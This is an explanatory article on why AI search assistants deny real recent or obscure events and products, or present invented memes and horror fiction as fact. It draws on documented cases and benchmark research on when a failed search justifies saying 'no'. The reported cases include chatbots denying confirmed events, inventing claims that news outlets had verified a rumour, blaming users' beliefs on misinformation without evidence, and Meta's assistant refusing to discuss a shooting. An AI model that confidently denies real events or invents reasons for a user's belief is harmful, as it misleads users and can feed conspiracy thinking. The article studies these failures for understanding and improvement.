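# Why AI search systems deny or invent recent and obscure online content

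## What is a false denial, and how does an AI search system produce an answer?

A false denial is a statement that something real does not exist or did not happen. AI assistants with web search, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes make false denials about events, organisations, memes and online discussions. They also sometimes explain something that a user or a prankster made up as if it were real. Either mistake can begin at several points between the question and the reply.

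Suppose someone photographed a heron standing in a supermarket trolley a week ago, and thousands of people have since captioned the picture, turning it into a meme called "Trolley Heron". A user who has seen the name in a group chat asks an assistant, "What is the Trolley Heron meme?"

### What the model has before any search

The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes the first stage of training, called pre-training, as a process of predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. This text has no labels marking statements as true or false. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. This shapes how the model responds to users, including how readily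 it replies "I don't know".

An AI assistant consists of one or more models and the software around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. The distinction matters because some false denials originate in the model and others in the software around it.

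Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A week-old meme almost certainly falls after it. If the model replies without searching, it is answering from memory, meaning what training left in the model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model and does not file away documents, so the model has no catalogue in which to look up "Trolley Heron" and find the entry missing.

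Web search is meant to make up for this. The general technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system retrieves text from an outside source, such as web results or a company database, and the model uses that text to write its reply.

### From the question to the reply

In most current products, a search happens only if the model's output contains a request to the search tool. Otherwise, the model replies directly. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, lists when Claude searches, including for recent events, prices and scores, facts about organisations or people that may have changed, and explicit requests to look something up. Claude replies directly to greetings and to requests for established facts or creative writing. According to OpenAI's documentation, its main interface for developers also leaves the choice to the model, but another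 of its interfaces retrieves from the web before every reply. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) explains that platforms do not search by default for every question because searching takes computing power and time. The companies do not disclose exactly how they route questions.

This step is difficult for the Trolley Heron question because the question contains no date or word like "latest", and nothing in the name shows that the meme is new. If the model answers from memory instead of searching, it will have no information about the meme.

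Once the model requests a search, it must turn the user's message into a query. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traced this step in conversations donated by users of four assistants. The models compress long messages into short queries, nearly all under ten to fifteen words, and take words from earlier in the conversation as well as from the latest message. They often issue several queries, at once or in sequence, and the later ones tend to add names, places and dates. A badly chosen query can miss the content the user asked about. "Heron in shopping trolley" might bring up a wildlife rescue, and a query containing last year's date would steer the search away from a week-old meme.

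The search tool then compares the query with an index, the stored collection of pages that it can return. According to Google's guide for website owners, automated programs called crawlers build Google's index by following links and downloading pages. Other software then analyses each page and may store it, and only stored pages can appear in the results. There is no central registry of web pages, so the crawlers have to discover each one, and Google does not guarantee that it will crawl or index any particular page. Site owners block crawlers from some pages, and other pages require a login. A new meme may appear mostly on pages like these.

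The contents of the index also differ between assistants. Amani and colleagues observed that the search engines behind different assistants favour different sites, so a forum that fills one assistant's results can be missing from another's. Developers who build on these tools can narrow the range further. OpenAI's search tool has a setting that restricts it to cached or indexed material and a filter that blocks chosen sites. The sample code for a medical question blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. "Retrieval gap" is a useful general term for any reason that online content does not reach the model, such as no search taking place or the index lacking the page.

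The tool returns a ranked list. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test for search agents (models that search repeatedly to answer a question), the list has up to ten results, each with an address and a snippet, the short extract that a search tool shows before anyone opens the page. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) points out that retrieval tools return their top-ranked passages even when the index contains nothing that answers the query, so a failed search looks exactly like a successful one. Anthropic's tool can return an empty list when nothing matches, but "heron" and "trolley" are ordinary words and will usually match something. The model may then get ten pages about birds and supermarkets, which it can wrongly use to construct an explanation of the meme or take as proof that the meme does not exist.

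OpenAI's tool treats searching, opening a page and finding text within it as separate actions, and a model can reply after the search alone. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) uses the term "snippet-only" for cases in which the model searches but opens no page. If one result is a forum thread about Trolley Heron, for example, the snippet might show only the first post, which asks whether it is real, while the explanation comes in the ninth reply. A model that stops at the snippet lacks the answer even though the right page is in its results. Evidence can also be lost in newer versions of Anthropic's tool, where the model writes code to filter the results before they enter the text it works from. This reduces cost, but an over-strict filter could discard the page containing the answer.

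The final step is writing the reply. In Google's account of how Gemini uses search, the model processes the results, combines the information and writes a response with citations. The model also draws on its own memory, which can override the retrieved text. It can be given a clear and accurate page about Trolley Heron and still answer from memory, or dismiss the page as a joke.

### The possible outcomes

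The system can reply that the meme exists, deny that it exists, or report that it could not find the meme. Whether the reply is a mistake depends on whether the meme is real.

| | The system affirms it | The system denies it | The system reports that it could not find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The thing is real** | Correct if the details are right; fabrication if it invents details | False denial | Abstention: the user goes without an answer |
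| **The thing is not real** | Fabrication | Correct denial | Abstention: the user remains unsure |

Fabrication means inventing something that does not exist, or inventing details about something that does. An assistant that correctly identifies Trolley Heron as a meme still fabricates if it credits the photograph to someone who did not take it. Abstention means replying "I don't know" or "I could not find it" instead of giving an answer. It is honest only if what the system says about its search is true, so a system that claims to have searched when it has not is fabricating an account of its own actions.

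A denial is an answer, though it is easy to mistake for a cautious reply close to abstention. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on training search agents, distinguishes the two by writing the agent's final output as *y* ∈ *A* ∪ {⊥}, where *A* is the set of valid answers and ⊥ stands for abstention, for example the output "not enough information". For the question "Is Trolley Heron a real meme?", both "yes" and "no" belong to *A*, so a "no" needs its own support just as a "yes" does.

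A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, so the term covers both false denials and fabrications. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI's article sorts replies into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. False denials and fabrications both count as errors in this scheme, although a change that reduces one could increase the other. For example, an assistant that denied everything unfamiliar would never invent a meme, but it would deny every new one.

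A stale answer is one that was once true but is now out of date. Some false denials are stale answers. For example, "There is no meme of that name" was correct eight days ago. An unanswerable question is one that the available evidence cannot settle, so the assistant should abstain. Whether a question is answerable depends on both the question and the evidence available. If one assistant's index has the forum thread and another's does not, the same question about Trolley Heron is answerable only for the first.

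### "I found nothing" and "it does not exist"

An AI search system that finds no page about Trolley Heron can accurately say "I found no page about Trolley Heron", whatever the reason it found none. "There is no Trolley Heron meme" is a claim about the world rather than the search, and it follows only if the search covered everything in which the meme could have appeared.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a question about a conference: did any paper there, in any track, have a certain phrase in its title? If none of the top twenty results of a keyword search contains the phrase, the answer remains unknown. If the complete official index of titles doesn't contain it, the answer is no. The same titles could appear in either case, so the answer depends on whether they are all the titles there are. *ClosureBench* (2026), which tests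 the same ability, also treats absence as support for a denial only when the source is complete.

Min and colleagues use the term "over-closure" for the mistake of concluding "no" from evidence too incomplete to support more than "unknown". The term describes the reasoning, whereas "false denial" describes the result, so over-closure can occur without a false denial. If the user had invented Trolley Heron to test the assistant, a flat "no" after ten irrelevant results would be correct but would still be over-closure.

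No web search covers the web as fully as a complete conference index covers its conference, but a failed search can still be evidence that something doesn't exist. The evidence is stronger when the search would probably have found the thing if it existed, so a failed search counts for much more with a major earthquake than with a joke in a small forum. Some replies also blur the difference between reporting a failed search and denying that something exists. "I can find no evidence that this meme exists" strictly reports only the result of a search, but many readers will take it as a denial.

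### Recent content and obscure content

Trolley Heron is hard for an assistant because it is recent and because it is obscure, and these are separate difficulties.

Recent content appears after the model was trained, so the model cannot have learned about it, however famous the event, and an answer from memory will be out of date. A search can quickly solve the problem if many sites report the event within hours, as they do with an election result. The main risks are then that the system does not search or that the model rejects the results as false. Developers can also solve the problem for a given event by training a later model on newer text.

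A model can fail on obscure content even when it is fifteen years old and well within the period that the training data covers, because little text about it exists. According to OpenAI's article, models can learn spelling from patterns but cannot predict arbitrary, low-frequency facts that way. A detail that appears in only one or two documents may therefore leave no reliable trace. Search helps less than it does for a big news story, since the few relevant pages may be missing from the index or rank below better-known pages that share the same words. A later training cutoff does not help much either, because the newer data is unlikely to contain much more about something like an old thread on a hobbyists' forum.

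Memes and forum threads are often both recent and obscure. In its first week, a meme is too new to be in any model's training data, and a search tool may not find an article explaining it, even if very many people have seen it. Assistants therefore probably do worse on such content than on major news. Direct evidence for this is thin because the best-documented false denials concern public events, where journalists quickly noticed the mistake and could easily show that the event had happened.

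## Which real things have AI systems denied?

Journalists have documented false denials of a government body, two shootings, a military raid and a best-selling phone. Most of the denials concerned events that were hours or days old. The clearest case is the government body, which had been in the news for months, and the pages linked beside the denial contradicted it.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

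The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was the body that Elon Musk ran in 2025 to cut US federal spending. That September, a user of the social network Bluesky searched Google for the number of deaths that DOGE's cuts to essential programmes had caused. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the ordinary results, described DOGE as "fictional" and as coming from "a political satire or conspiracy theory". Gizmodo's *Google Is Telling People DOGE Never Existed* confirms that the result could be recreated and quotes another line: "there is no actual government department named DOGE".

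None of the linked pages supported this. The closest was a page by the Democrats on the House Budget Committee titled "The So-Called 'DOGE'", but they describe DOGE there as an organisation in the Executive Office of the President, without cabinet rank or the legal power to alter funds that Congress has appropriated. The other links included the legal site Lawfare and a think tank, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, and neither treated DOGE as satire. Google did not explain the error to Gizmodo, but a spokesperson called the overview "clearly incorrect" and said that it violated the company's policies on civic information and that Google was taking action.

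The committee's page suggests a possible cause of the mistake, though Google has not confirmed it. DOGE was not legally a department, as its critics often pointed out. A model summarizing several hostile pages could have shortened "DOGE is not a real department" to "DOGE is not real". The links show that the system could reach relevant pages, so a missing search or a gap in the index is an unlikely explanation, but they do not prove that the model processed the full text of each page.

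### Two shootings and a raid

The other denials of public events came while the news was still breaking. An early one followed the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and it is unusual because the company published its own account, *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, by Kaplan (2024), Meta's vice-president for global policy. According to Kaplan, the web was full of confusion after the shooting, including claims that it had never happened, so Meta programmed its assistant not to answer questions about it. The assistant gave a generic reply that it could not provide any information, and some users complained that it was refusing to discuss the event. In what Kaplan calls a small number of cases, the assistant answered anyway and sometimes asserted that the shooting had not happened.

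The generic reply was an abstention that Meta imposed on the model, while the assertion was a false denial. Meta later regretted both. Kaplan attributes the denials to training data that predated the event and admits that the company should have replaced the generic reply sooner. Abstaining is sensible while early reports are confused, but it becomes a failure once news outlets have widely confirmed the story.

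On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Videos of the shooting spread on X, where users can tag xAI's chatbot, Grok, to get a public reply. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that when one user asked whether Kirk could have survived, Grok replied that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh" and "survives this one easily". Another user objected that Kirk had been shot in the neck. In its next replies, Grok called the footage "a meme edit" with effects added for comedy and described Kirk as "fine and active as ever".

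The footage was authentic. Hany Farid, a professor at UC Berkeley, analysed several of the circulating videos and found no evidence of tampering, according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025).

In one exchange, Grok's reply mentioned that multiple news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but still called the matter a "meme" that appeared to be satirical commentary. The model had therefore received the correct information and misclassified it.

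Grok's replies continued to conflict after the death was confirmed. Futurism quotes Grok as writing that official statements had confirmed the death and then, the next morning, that "no credible reports confirm his death". By Thursday morning, the day after the shooting, it seemed to Engadget that Grok's replies treated Kirk as dead, though they still referred to an unrelated "meme video". CBS News found a dozen Grok posts from that day that described Kirk as alive. These accounts can all be right, because Grok writes a new reply for each user who tags it and its replies can contradict each other.

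The AI search company Perplexity had a bot on X that worked similarly. On 11 September the bot told a user that "the original tweet contains some misinformation" because, it claimed, Kirk was still alive. CBS News found another post, since deleted, in which the bot described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on Kirk's death was fabricated.

X did not respond to NewsGuard or CBS News. Perplexity told CBS News that it "never claims to be 100% accurate" and that the bot lacked improvements made to its other products. Perplexity has since removed the bot from X.

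Grok dismissed real reports about this event and also invented others. When asked about a rumour that named a Utah Democrat as the suspect, it replied that CNN, *The New York Times* and Fox News had verified the name. NewsGuard found that none of them had reported it, and the man, a 77-year-old retired banker, said he had been in Toronto at the time.

The third case began early on 3 January 2026, when US forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine *Wired* asked four AI systems why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, since most people use those, and added Perplexity, which advertises "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces much of the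 systems' output.

ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen" and stated that there had been no invasion or capture and that Maduro was still in power. It listed possible sources of the user's confusion, including "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity replied that "credible reporting or official records" did not support the premise of the question, and that any sensational claims the user was seeing probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake, according to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. He also points out that accurate reports were already online when *Wired* asked its question.

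Perplexity's reply included the outdated statement that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". CJR considers the reply technically accurate because it included that date. This is too generous, because the date applies only to the statement about the presidency. The reply gave no date for its statement that no invasion had taken place, and applied that statement to what the user was seeing that morning.

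The denials did not last. A couple of hours later, Marcus found that ChatGPT had apparently been corrected. That afternoon, a Slashdot reader asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot the same question and got accurate answers. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center also got a correct answer from ChatGPT two days after the raid. The cause of the errors remains in dispute. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud".

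### A phone that had been on sale for nine months

AI systems have also denied things that were no longer breaking news, when the mistake can't be blamed on early reports that are scarce and sometimes wrong. *ChatGPT doesn't believe the iPhone 16 Pro exists* (2025), an article in the technology magazine T3, describes one case. T3's editor, Mat Gallagher, was preparing an article in praise of ChatGPT's search when he asked it, on 17 June 2025, for the best phone for a middle-aged man. ChatGPT recommended the iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max and cited no sources. When Gallagher asked whether there was a newer model, ChatGPT replied that the iPhone 16 was "expected in Fall 2024", a date eight months in the past.

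Apple released the iPhone 16 Pro in September 2024, and Gallagher reviewed it. Gallagher told ChatGPT this and pointed it to the review, but ChatGPT replied that there "might be some confusion here" and that the phone "has not officially been released". When asked for a picture, it said that no confirmed images existed. T3's report includes no comment from OpenAI.

Gallagher then tried a slightly different query, "best phone", and ChatGPT returned information about the iPhone 16 series, with pictures, so it could find the phone. The missing sources and out-of-date forecast in the first conversation suggest that the model was answering from its training data, though a transcript alone cannot prove it. The corrections apparently did not prompt a search, and each new reply stayed consistent with the earlier ones.

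### The missing memes and forum threads

Well-sourced cases in which a system denied a real meme or forum discussion are hard to find. Most documented cases involve public events or, as with the iPhone, famous products. Perhaps the closest published example comes from a PC Gamer writer who searched Google for the slogan of an internet forum remembered from adolescence, "Grimmest and Most Frostbitten Kvlt of Fool's Gold". The AI Overview identified the subject as iron pyrite and explained the word "kvlt" through the value of fool's gold in *World of Warcraft*. This is a fabrication and not a denial, but the writer still got an answer about something else instead of the real forum.

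Few such cases are documented, but that is only weak evidence that they are rare, because several things keep them from being reported. In nearly all the documented denials, the person who reported the error already knew the truth. *Wired*'s staff had seen the news, and Gallagher had held the phone. People usually ask about an obscure meme because they do not know whether it is real, so they may believe a confident "no" and have nothing to report.

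Even a user who suspects an error may struggle to prove it. Anyone can check that Maduro was in US custody, but proving that a joke was circulating in a small forum before the user asked about it requires a dated thread or an archived copy. News editors also have little reason to report such an error.

Collections of AI failures have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Kirk errors, *Incident 1205*, is based on a single outside report, by NewsGuard. The database accepts variants of a known incident that are unreported elsewhere, which implies that a new incident normally needs outside coverage. The entry also refers to a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. That monitor collects incidents automatically from reputable news sources. A denial that no outlet covers is therefore unlikely to appear in either collection.

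### Inventions presented as real

Memes do appear in recorded cases of the opposite error, in which a chatbot treats something invented as real. In an early example, from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, a Tumblr user asked ChatGPT to explain the "Linoleum harvest" meme, which did not exist, and ChatGPT explained it. Another user reported that ChatGPT at first correctly denied that the businessman Herman Cain had ever been US president. The user then had it summarise an invented Reddit meme, "Boron Pastry", and when the conversation returned to President Cain, ChatGPT no longer objected. Accepting one invention seems to have made ChatGPT more likely to accept another. ChatGPT mostly answered from memory then, so these cases show that a model can make this error without a search engine.

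A search engine does not necessarily prevent the error. In April 2025, people discovered that typing a made-up phrase into Google with the word "meaning" often produced an AI Overview explaining it as an established saying. In the best-known example, the overview explained "you can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that nobody can trick the same person twice. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) reports the same result with other invented phrases. The overview explained the phrase even though a notice below it stated that Google had found no results for the exact wording.

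The programmer Simon Willison tested the phrase "a swan won't prevent a hurricane". The AI interpreted the swan as something small and harmless, and linked to a page about Hurricane Milton and another about "black swans", a business term for rare and unforeseen events. Each page shares a word with the phrase but is otherwise unrelated to it.

Presenting the phrase as a saying that people use is a fabrication, although guessing at an unfamiliar phrase's meaning is reasonable and the guess about the badger is a decent one. Google told Android Authority that these are "false premise" searches, for which its systems look for the most relevant results in limited web content. The company used the term "data voids" for topics with little relevant material, and said it had made changes so that AI Overviews appear less often for them. However, Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search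 Results & Typos*, reported in October that Google still often shows an overview when it cannot match a query to specific pages. One of the replies suggests that the query may be a typo or random keyboard input, which is harmless.

In June 2026, AI Overviews presented fiction from the SCP Foundation as fact, an error that missing pages don't explain. The SCP Foundation is a large collaborative project whose writers describe imaginary monsters and objects in the style of official research files. In *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real*, Dupré found at least 20 entries treated this way. A search for "SCP-565" produced a description of a severed human head that crawls across the seabed like a crab. The overview named the dead man, cited DNA and dental records, and recommended the "official" document for further reading. "SCP-426" is a fictional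 toaster that makes everyone who mentions it refer to it in the first person, and the overview for it began "Hello, I am SCP-426".

Some overviews mentioned "lore" or a "universe", but very few described the entries as fictional, although the project's site carries a prominent disclaimer. Google did not immediately reply to Dupré. When the site Digital Trends repeated some of the searches, a few overviews now included the word "fictional", according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026).

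The SCP overviews largely repeated what the stories contain, but presented the fiction as fact. The same product made the opposite error in the DOGE case, where it had plenty of factual material but presented its subject as satire.

### The reason that comes with the denial

In all the denials of 2025 and 2026, the AI systems also gave a reason why the user was supposedly mistaken. They attributed the DOGE claim to satire, the Kirk claim to a comic edit or a hypothetical scenario, the Maduro claim to misinformation, and the iPhone claim to confusion. None of the systems had evidence for the reason it gave. No misleading headline had deceived *Wired*'s staff about Venezuela, for example. Each reply therefore denied something true and invented an explanation for why the user believed it.

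The invented reason also makes the denial harder to correct. If a system has blamed the user's belief on misinformation, it can dismiss further evidence the same way, as Perplexity's bot did when it cast doubt on a White House statement and Grok did when it treated confirmed news of a death as part of the joke. Such replies may be worse for users than a bare "no". CJR warns that they may persuade people that someone has manipulated them. After the Kirk shooting, conspiracy-minded accounts were already claiming that the real video was AI-generated, and Grok's replies appeared to support that claim.

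Developers cannot simply forbid such explanations, because they are often correct. Someone who asks whether the toaster in SCP-426 is dangerous should be told that it comes from a horror story, and false reports did circulate after both shootings. Calling something satire is a factual claim, so a system should do it only when a source identifies the item as satire, as the SCP Foundation's disclaimer does. The systems that denied the raid on Caracas and the killing of Kirk had no such source.

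Cases like these prove that an error is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens. Dupré found 20 mistaken overviews without reporting how many searches it took, and the dozen Grok posts that CBS News identified come from an unknown total. Google told CBS News that the "vast majority" of queries about the Kirk shooting returned accurate responses, but gave no figure. People share screenshots of absurd answers rather than ordinary correct ones, so the failures that reach the press are a biased sample. The Maduro test is also too small to rank the four products, because *Wired* published one question asked on one morning, and Claude or Gemini might have failed on another.

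It is also hard to tell whether a system would give the same answer again. The DOGE result and the idiom error are the best supported cases, because Gizmodo recreated the first and several people reproduced the second with their own phrases. ChatGPT's denial of the iPhone went away when the wording changed, and its denial of the Maduro raid went away within hours. A later correct answer could mean that the company fixed the fault, that more news reached the index, that the system ran a search it had skipped before, or that the model produced a different reply by chance. A screenshot shows only the final text, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened without a record of the searches and the pages they returned, which companies seldom publish.

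## When does failing to find something show that it does not exist?

AI search systems were wrong to deny the Maduro raid and the existence of the iPhone 16 Pro, but sometimes "no" is the right answer. A user who asks about the invented "Linoleum harvest" meme should ideally be told that it doesn't exist. Whether a failed search justifies that answer depends on how much the source searched leaves out, a problem database researchers have studied since the 1970s.

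### Closed and open worlds

The closed-world assumption treats anything that a source does not list as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates the closed-world assumption with an airline's database. If the database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, we can reasonably conclude that the flight does not connect those cities, because an airline records all its flights.

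Reiter also explains why databases need the assumption. Suppose a school has four teachers and three students, and its database contains four facts about who teaches whom. Under the open-world assumption, a search for teachers who do not teach student B returns no names, because the database contains no facts about who does not teach B. To answer such questions, the school would also have to enter the eight negative facts. In most subjects the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones, so it is easier to store only the positive ones and treat everything else as false. But Reiter warns that this "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If the school leaves out an entry because it is unsure whether a teacher has a certain student, the database will return an unjustified "no".

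A web search does not meet that condition, because its index lacks many pages and the tool returns only a few of the pages in the index. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on large stores of facts such as Wikidata, reports that most web-scale ones use the open-world assumption. One reason it gives is that social media content, such as memes, appears continuously and quickly, while the people and programs that record it have limited time.

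Fact-checkers that rely on retrieved text need the same caution. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's memorised knowledge into an encyclopedia, uses a model to check each claim against evidence. The prompt requires a verdict of "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence does not mention something. Without this rule, a model acting as judge treats missing evidence as refutation and counts too many claims as false.

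Razniewski and colleagues point out, however, that a system that applies the open-world assumption everywhere can never answer "no" to a query, while one that applies the closed-world assumption answers "no" too often. Researchers therefore also use a partial closed-world assumption, which treats a source as open except where someone has declared it complete. For example, if a film database declares that it lists a film's whole cast, an actor missing from the list was not in the film. A count can also show that a list is complete. If 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics and a list has 218 correct names, nobody else has won it.

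### What a failed search does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a failed search lowers the chance that a meme exists. For Trolley Heron it needs four numbers:

- *p*, the chance before any search that the meme exists
- *c*, the chance that the index has a page about the meme if it exists
- *a*, the chance that one query finds the page if the index has it
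- *k*, the number of queries that have failed

If the meme does not exist, every query fails. If it does exist, there are two ways for all *k* queries to fail. The index may have no page about it, which has probability 1 − *c*, or the index may have a page that every query misses, which has probability *c*(1 − *a*)ᵏ. The chance that the meme exists after *k* failures is therefore:

*p*(1 − *c* + *c*(1 − *a*)ᵏ) / [*p*(1 − *c* + *c*(1 − *a*)ᵏ) + (1 − *p*)]

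Suppose *p* is 0.9, *c* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.6. The value of *p* is high because people seldom ask about a meme unless they have seen it somewhere. For a real meme, the chance that the first query fails is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.58. After that failure, the chance that the meme exists is 0.522 / (0.522 + 0.1), or about 84%. The table continues the calculation and compares the results with those for a complete index, where *c* is 1.

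| Failed queries | Chance that the meme exists if the index covers 70% of memes | Chance that it exists if the index is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 84% | 78% |
| 3 | 76% | 37% |
| 5 | 73% | 8% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.1% |

With the complete index, five failed queries are enough to make it unlikely that the meme exists. With the incomplete index, the chance that it exists never falls below 73%, however many queries fail. Each failed query makes it less likely that the search has missed a page in the index, but provides no evidence about memes that the index lacks. With these numbers, the index would have to cover more than 99.4% of real memes for repeated searching to bring the chance below 5%.

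In the first row of the table, the system has not searched, so it has no failed queries and the chance stays at 90%. The model would have no memory of a meme that appeared after its training cutoff, even if the meme were real, so not remembering it is no evidence against it.

These numbers are invented, and the results depend on them. If the meme had only a 50% chance of existing at the start, the lower limit with the incomplete index would be 23% instead of 73%. The formula also assumes that the queries are independent, meaning that one failure does not make the next more likely. Real queries about the same meme often share words and can fail for the same reason. If the assistant repeats an identical query and gets identical results, the chance stays at its value after the first failure, even with a complete index. The formula also assumes that no search ever seems to find a meme that does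 not exist. The AI Overview that explained an invented saying about a badger shows that real systems break this assumption.

Nobody knows the value of *c* for memes, but developers could estimate it. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method that biologists use to count fish. A biologist catches seven fish, marks and releases them, and makes another catch the next day. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the pond probably holds about 17 fish (7 / 0.4). They warn that for a database, the samples must come from the real world, not the database itself. For a search tool, developers could collect memes directly from group chats and forums, try many queries for each, and count how many memes the tool finds with at least one query.

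An AI can have good reason to stop searching for something without having good reason to say it does not exist. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use a similar model for an AI agent that lacks some information, such as a purchase specification. The agent can search old records, which may not contain it, or ask a human. They calculate the chance that the next search will succeed, which falls with each failure until asking the human is better than searching again. In the Trolley Heron example with the incomplete index, their formula gives the first query a 38% chance of success. The chance for the next query is 6% after three failures and 1% after five. Another search is almost pointless by then, even though the meme still probably exists.

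### Can models tell a complete source from a partial one?

The calculation treats the source's coverage as known, but a model often has to judge it from clues such as the name of a list. Min and colleagues tested this ability in August 2026 with the CROWN-QA benchmark. In every question, the item asked about is missing from the evidence, and the model must answer "no" or "unknown".

Their rule for a correct "no" is that the evidence must be complete for its scope, S(*E*), and that this scope must include everything in the scope of the question, S(*q*), so that S(*q*) ⊆ S(*E*). For example, a complete index of a conference's main-track papers can't settle a question about papers in all its tracks.

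The larger part of the benchmark, CROWN-Synth, has 2,500 pairs of invented examples about academic records, grants, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. The two examples in a pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in coverage. One pair asks whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and lists three titles without that phrase. In the first version, the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the answer is "no", while in the second they come from the "highlights digest", so the answer is "unknown". The second version has partial or unclear coverage in half of the pairs, and complete coverage of the wrong scope in the rest.

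The researchers expressed coverage in four ways:

- explicitly, as in "this is the complete list"
- in a paraphrase, such as "the official registry"
- only through the type of source, such as a master index or a digest
- misleadingly, by mentioning a complete source that does not make the displayed evidence complete

They tested three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B, under seven sets of instructions. The over-closure rate is the share of "unknown" cases in which the model answered "no", and the under-closure rate is the share of "no" cases in which it answered "unknown". Each cell below gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate.

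| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" when in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, with a second check | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Coverage certificate | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |
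| Certificate, with step-by-step reasoning | 25% / 4% | 18% / 7% | 40% / 2% |

Without the rule, all three models made more over-closure errors than under-closure errors. Qwen answered both halves of a pair correctly 43% of the time, Haiku 48% and Gemma 23%, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

The models did worst when they had to infer a source's coverage from its type. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they got both answers right in at least 94% of pairs with one partial source when the coverage was stated explicitly or paraphrased, but in 6% to 15% when only the type of source showed it. They usually answered "no" correctly for a master index, but they also answered "no" for a highlights digest, where the correct answer was "unknown". Gemma never answered "unknown" correctly for such a source under five of the seven sets of instructions.

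This result is the most relevant to web search, because search results seldom come with a statement that they are incomplete. But it depends on some debatable wording. The partial sources include an "activity feed" and a "briefing summary", and the researchers set the correct answers by how they built the examples, not by what human readers thought the phrases implied. Still, the models failed with all four types of partial source, so one odd phrase cannot explain the result.

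### What changing the instructions achieved

Stating the rule and adding step-by-step reasoning each helped all three models get more pairs right. The best results were 72% for Qwen, 80% for Haiku and 71% for Gemma. No set of instructions reliably fixed over-closure on partial evidence without causing new errors. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt reduced over-closure but increased under-closure in all three. Adding a check of the first answer made Qwen far too cautious and Gemma more likely to say "no" wrongly. Step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen and Haiku with complete sources but made them slightly worse at recognising partial sources from their type.

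The last two rows of the table use what Min and colleagues call a completeness certificate. The model fills in three fields: the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence, and whether that coverage is complete for the question. A fixed rule, not the model, then turns the last field into an answer of "no" or "unknown". Compared with simply stating the rule, the certificate improved overall accuracy for Qwen and Haiku but reduced it for Gemma.

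Certificates also help to locate mistakes. When the researchers looked for the first wrong field in each incorrect certificate, they found that it was the description of the evidence's coverage in 50% of Qwen's errors, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's. Misreading the question accounted for about a quarter of each model's errors. In the rest, the model described both the question and the coverage adequately but made the wrong final judgement. These fields record what a model wrote, which may differ from the process that produced its answer, but they suggest that developers should concentrate on how models judge the completeness of a source.

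### The same test with real documents

CROWN-Real, the other part of the benchmark, contains 533 sets of examples from conference proceedings and US drug labels. Each set has one question and three versions of the evidence. For the proceedings, the first version lists every title from two official collections, so the correct answer is "no". The second lists every title from only one of the collections, and the third lists some titles from both, so the correct answer in these two versions is "unknown".

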